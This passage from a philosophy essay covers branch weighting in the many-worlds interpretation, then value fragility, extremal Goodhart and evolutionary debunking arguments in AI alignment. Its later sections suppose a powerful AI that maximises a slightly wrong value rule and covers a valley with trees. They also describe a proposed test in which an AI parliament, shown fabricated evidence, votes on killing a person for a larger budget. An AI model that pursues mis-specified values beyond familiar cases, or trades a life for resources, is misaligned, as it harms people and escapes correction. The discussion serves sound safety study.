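Wallace replies that a branch counter would disagree with her own future selves. If she counts one branch for each result, the keeper's bet is worth −$5. But if the winner will go on to make a pointless measurement with three possible results, there will be three winning branches and one losing branch, and the bet is worth (30 − 20) ÷ 4 = $2.50. The winner doesn't care whether she makes the measurement, yet her earlier self has a strong reason to insist on it.

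Wallace and Greaves also say that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Branches form by decoherence, a continuous process in which parts of the quantum state stop interfering with one another, and it leaves no sharp boundaries between them. Drawing the boundaries slightly differently can change the count enormously without changing the total weight of each result. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) also rejects the old way of counting, but proposes another that makes sense under decoherence and gives ratios of branch counts that match the Born rule.

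The failure of branch counting doesn't show that Deutsch's proof works. In *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) objected almost immediately that the proof contained hidden assumptions about probability. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) makes a similar objection to a later version by Wallace, which assumed that outcomes with equal weight are equally likely. If we grant that assumption, we can divide any branch into pieces of equal weight and count them, so the assumption already amounts to the Born rule.

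Greaves thinks the problem is the step that split the keeper's two branches into ten. Deutsch needs the keeper to be indifferent between measuring the spin directly and measuring it in a way that creates ten branches. Few people care how a measuring device works as long as it does, but an Egalitarian cares how many successors she has, and the two methods produce different numbers of them. Requiring her to be indifferent therefore assumes that she is wrong. Greaves still accepts the Born rule, partly because a coherent alternative is so hard to find, but she treats it as close to a basic principle of rationality. She compares it to caring about one's own future, which most people do without being able to prove that they should.

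Wallace's 2009 theorem derives this indifference from other axioms, so the dispute is now about those axioms, especially the one that says branching in itself doesn't matter. Wallace defends this axiom by arguing that branching happens everywhere, all the time, and nobody can control it, so no agent could act on a preference about it. This is a good reason not to use the number of branches as a guide, but it is less clearly a reason to use their weights, so the case for weights also depends on the rest of the proof.

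Adlam and Barandes think that no version of the interpretation can explain the Born rule. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, that fraction becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble at random. Branches aren't drawn this way, because all of them happen. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) adds the Born rule to the interpretation as a postulate instead of proving it, much as theories with a single outcome do. Adlam and Barandes object to such postulates because branches are by-products of the basic physics. They compare adding one to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then decreeing that they must be yellow.

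The test checks only a theory's verdicts, so a theory can pass by postulating the old ones. Passing that way is no evidence for the theory. A proof like Wallace's would be better evidence, provided that people had reason to accept its axioms before they knew what the axioms implied.

### Caring about the losers

Even if Wallace's theorem is sound, it settles only how much weight an agent should give each branch. Her utilities are up to her, and they might change when she learns that every outcome is real. Huw Price argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that whenever a theory adds something to the world, it adds something people might care about.

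Price imagines losing his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, and since the risks are small, he agrees. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is now much less happy about the operation, even when told that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight. Price concludes that choosing between branches is like distributing goods among people. A fair-minded person might refuse to let anyone fall below a certain level just to give others a modest benefit. He complains that the theorem excludes such people by assuming that agents care only about what happens within each branch.

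Wallace answers that an agent can express most of this concern through her utilities. Suppose the keeper begins to pity the version of herself who loses the bet, and now counts the $20 loss as −30. The bet is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so she refuses it. She still follows the Born rule, but her decision has changed, and by her old utilities she gives up an expected $1. If she refused any risk of suffering in any branch, however low its weight, she would break another of Wallace's axioms, which requires that a small enough change in the options never reverse a preference.

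So the many-worlds interpretation adds up to normality for the keeper only if she uses the weights and her utilities don't change. Wallace's theorem is about the first condition. On the second, he says he feels no inclination to change his own utilities, even if people call him callous.

### Where agreement runs out

Wallace's theorem rests on axioms that cover bets nobody has ever made, as well as familiar ones. Most theories of value have no such theorem supporting them. People check them against a list of cases, and a theory can fit the whole list and still give badly wrong answers in other cases.

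Two rules value a valley by the number of apple trees in it. The first gives one point for every tree. The second does the same up to 100 trees, but subtracts a point for each tree after that, because the trees begin to crowd out meadows and houses.

| Trees | Points under the first rule | Points under the second rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −800 |

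Growers with spades have never managed more than 80 trees. Within that range, the two rules agree on the utility of every outcome, so they also agree about every choice the growers have faced, including gambles. An agent with machines could plant 1,000. Under the first rule it should plant them all, but under the second that would be far worse than leaving the valley empty.

The gale that brought down the keeper's old tree accidentally created a case that her values didn't cover. In the valley, the agent creates such a case through its own actions. If it maximises the first rule, it will plant as many trees as it can, and the more it plants beyond 100, the further the rules diverge.

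Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, discusses a general form of this worry in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Yudkowsky has argued that value is "fragile", so that an extremely powerful agent whose values differed slightly from ours could produce a future with almost nothing good in it. An agent that lacked our dislike of boredom, for example, might replay one ideal experience for ever. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is called "extremal Goodhart". Two utility functions may be correlated over a small range of outcomes but unrelated over a much larger one. If so, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is probably no better, by the right one, than a random outcome.

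Moral theories may be related in this way. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor, partly because they built their theories to fit judgements like these. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. Both would treat a child's toothache, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it.

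Carlsmith doesn't think the argument for fragility is conclusive. It still needs an explanation of when and why the two utility functions diverge. Stated without limits, the argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky regards as worthless. If every small difference in values were fatal, people would be as dangerous to one another as a machine that wanted only paperclips, and you couldn't trust your own future self after it had read a moving book. Carlsmith thinks many people would do much better than the paperclip machine as dictator of the universe. He also points out that societies have never depended on everyone having the same values. They rely partly on checks and balances to keep any one person from having that much power.

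The danger in the valley depends on both the second rule and the agent's power. If the second rule levelled off at 100 points instead of falling, an agent that planted 1,000 trees would do no harm by that rule. We can't tell from the growers' choices whether the rule levels off or falls, because none of them involved more than 80 trees. If the agent could never plant more than 80 trees, the difference between the rules would have no effect.

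This limits what the fifth step can achieve. As an agent becomes more capable, it gains new options, and familiar cases may become a small share of its choices. A theory could lead the agent to choose correctly in every drought and still lead it to cover the valley with trees.

### Should the old verdicts survive?

In 1750 many Europeans regarded slavery as normal, so a theory that condemned it would have failed a test based on their verdicts. Defenders of the test can reply that opponents of slavery appealed to other familiar verdicts, such as that it is wrong to beat innocent people or sell their children, and asked why these didn't apply to slaves. Reform often works like this, but it requires people to decide which old verdicts to give up, and the test so far treats them all alike.

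One way to decide is to ask where a verdict came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) starts from a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values without tracking what is right, and so we aren't justified in holding them.

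Some of these arguments target particular values, such as favouring one's own species or wanting wrongdoers to suffer. Others target all moral values at once. If one of these global arguments succeeded, it would discredit every verdict on the list, including those reformers appeal to. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible. When an argument would overturn a very large part of what we believe, rejecting it may be more reasonable than revising everything else.

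A narrower argument against one value can also undermine others. Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to reject human prejudice against other species because the prejudice grew out of tribal instincts. It might then reject everything else with tribal roots, perhaps including the importance of friends and family.

Debunking arguments challenge the justification for a belief. The keeper's care for her tree is not a belief that could be unjustified, so she could learn that it grew out of an ancestral taste for fruit and go on caring. Her belief that the tree deserves her care is more vulnerable to debunking. Some philosophers hope to avoid debunking by holding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, but Dale and Saad doubt that this is enough. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would still accept after reflecting with full information, and that someone who believes wasting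 food is always wrong would drop that belief after learning how it evolved. The belief's evolutionary history then counts against it, even though moral facts depend on attitudes.

Someone who wants to keep the test can answer both reformers and debunkers by treating it as a presumption, so that an old verdict stands until there is a good enough reason to give it up. Suppose the keeper is 95 per cent sure of a familiar moral verdict and 80 per cent sure of a new theory, for unrelated reasons, and then discovers that they contradict each other. Three possibilities remain:

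- The verdict is right and the theory wrong: 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19
- The theory is right and the verdict wrong: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04
- Both are wrong: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

These add up to 0.24. Dividing each by that total shows that she should now be about 79 per cent sure of the verdict and 17 per cent sure of the theory. But if a debunking argument had already reduced her confidence in the verdict to 50 per cent, the same contradiction would leave her 17 per cent sure of the verdict and 67 per cent sure of the theory.

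Her reason for doubting the verdict must be independent of the theory. Otherwise, supporters of any theory could excuse its failures by dismissing every verdict that contradicts it as a prejudice.

Dale and Saad have a practical reason for making the presumption strong in powerful AI systems. Responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, but responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They would therefore prefer an AI to change its values too little rather than too much, as long as people can correct it later. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different philosophical outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test the parliament, researchers might show its members fabricated evidence that humans' belief in the badness of early death evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The members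 would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly bigger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. If the parliament required consensus, one vote against the killing would be enough for it to pass the test.

This caution can do harm. For someone enslaved in 1750, a policy of changing too little and correcting the mistake later meant remaining enslaved. Dale and Saad's proposal assumes that temporary inaction is safer than action, and they acknowledge that this is false in some settings, such as driving on a motorway.

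A presumption in favour of old verdicts also doesn't help when there are no old verdicts. Nobody has a settled view about a valley with 1,000 apple trees, for example. A careful agent would need some other policy there, such as planting a few trees at a time and stopping if the valley's residents object.
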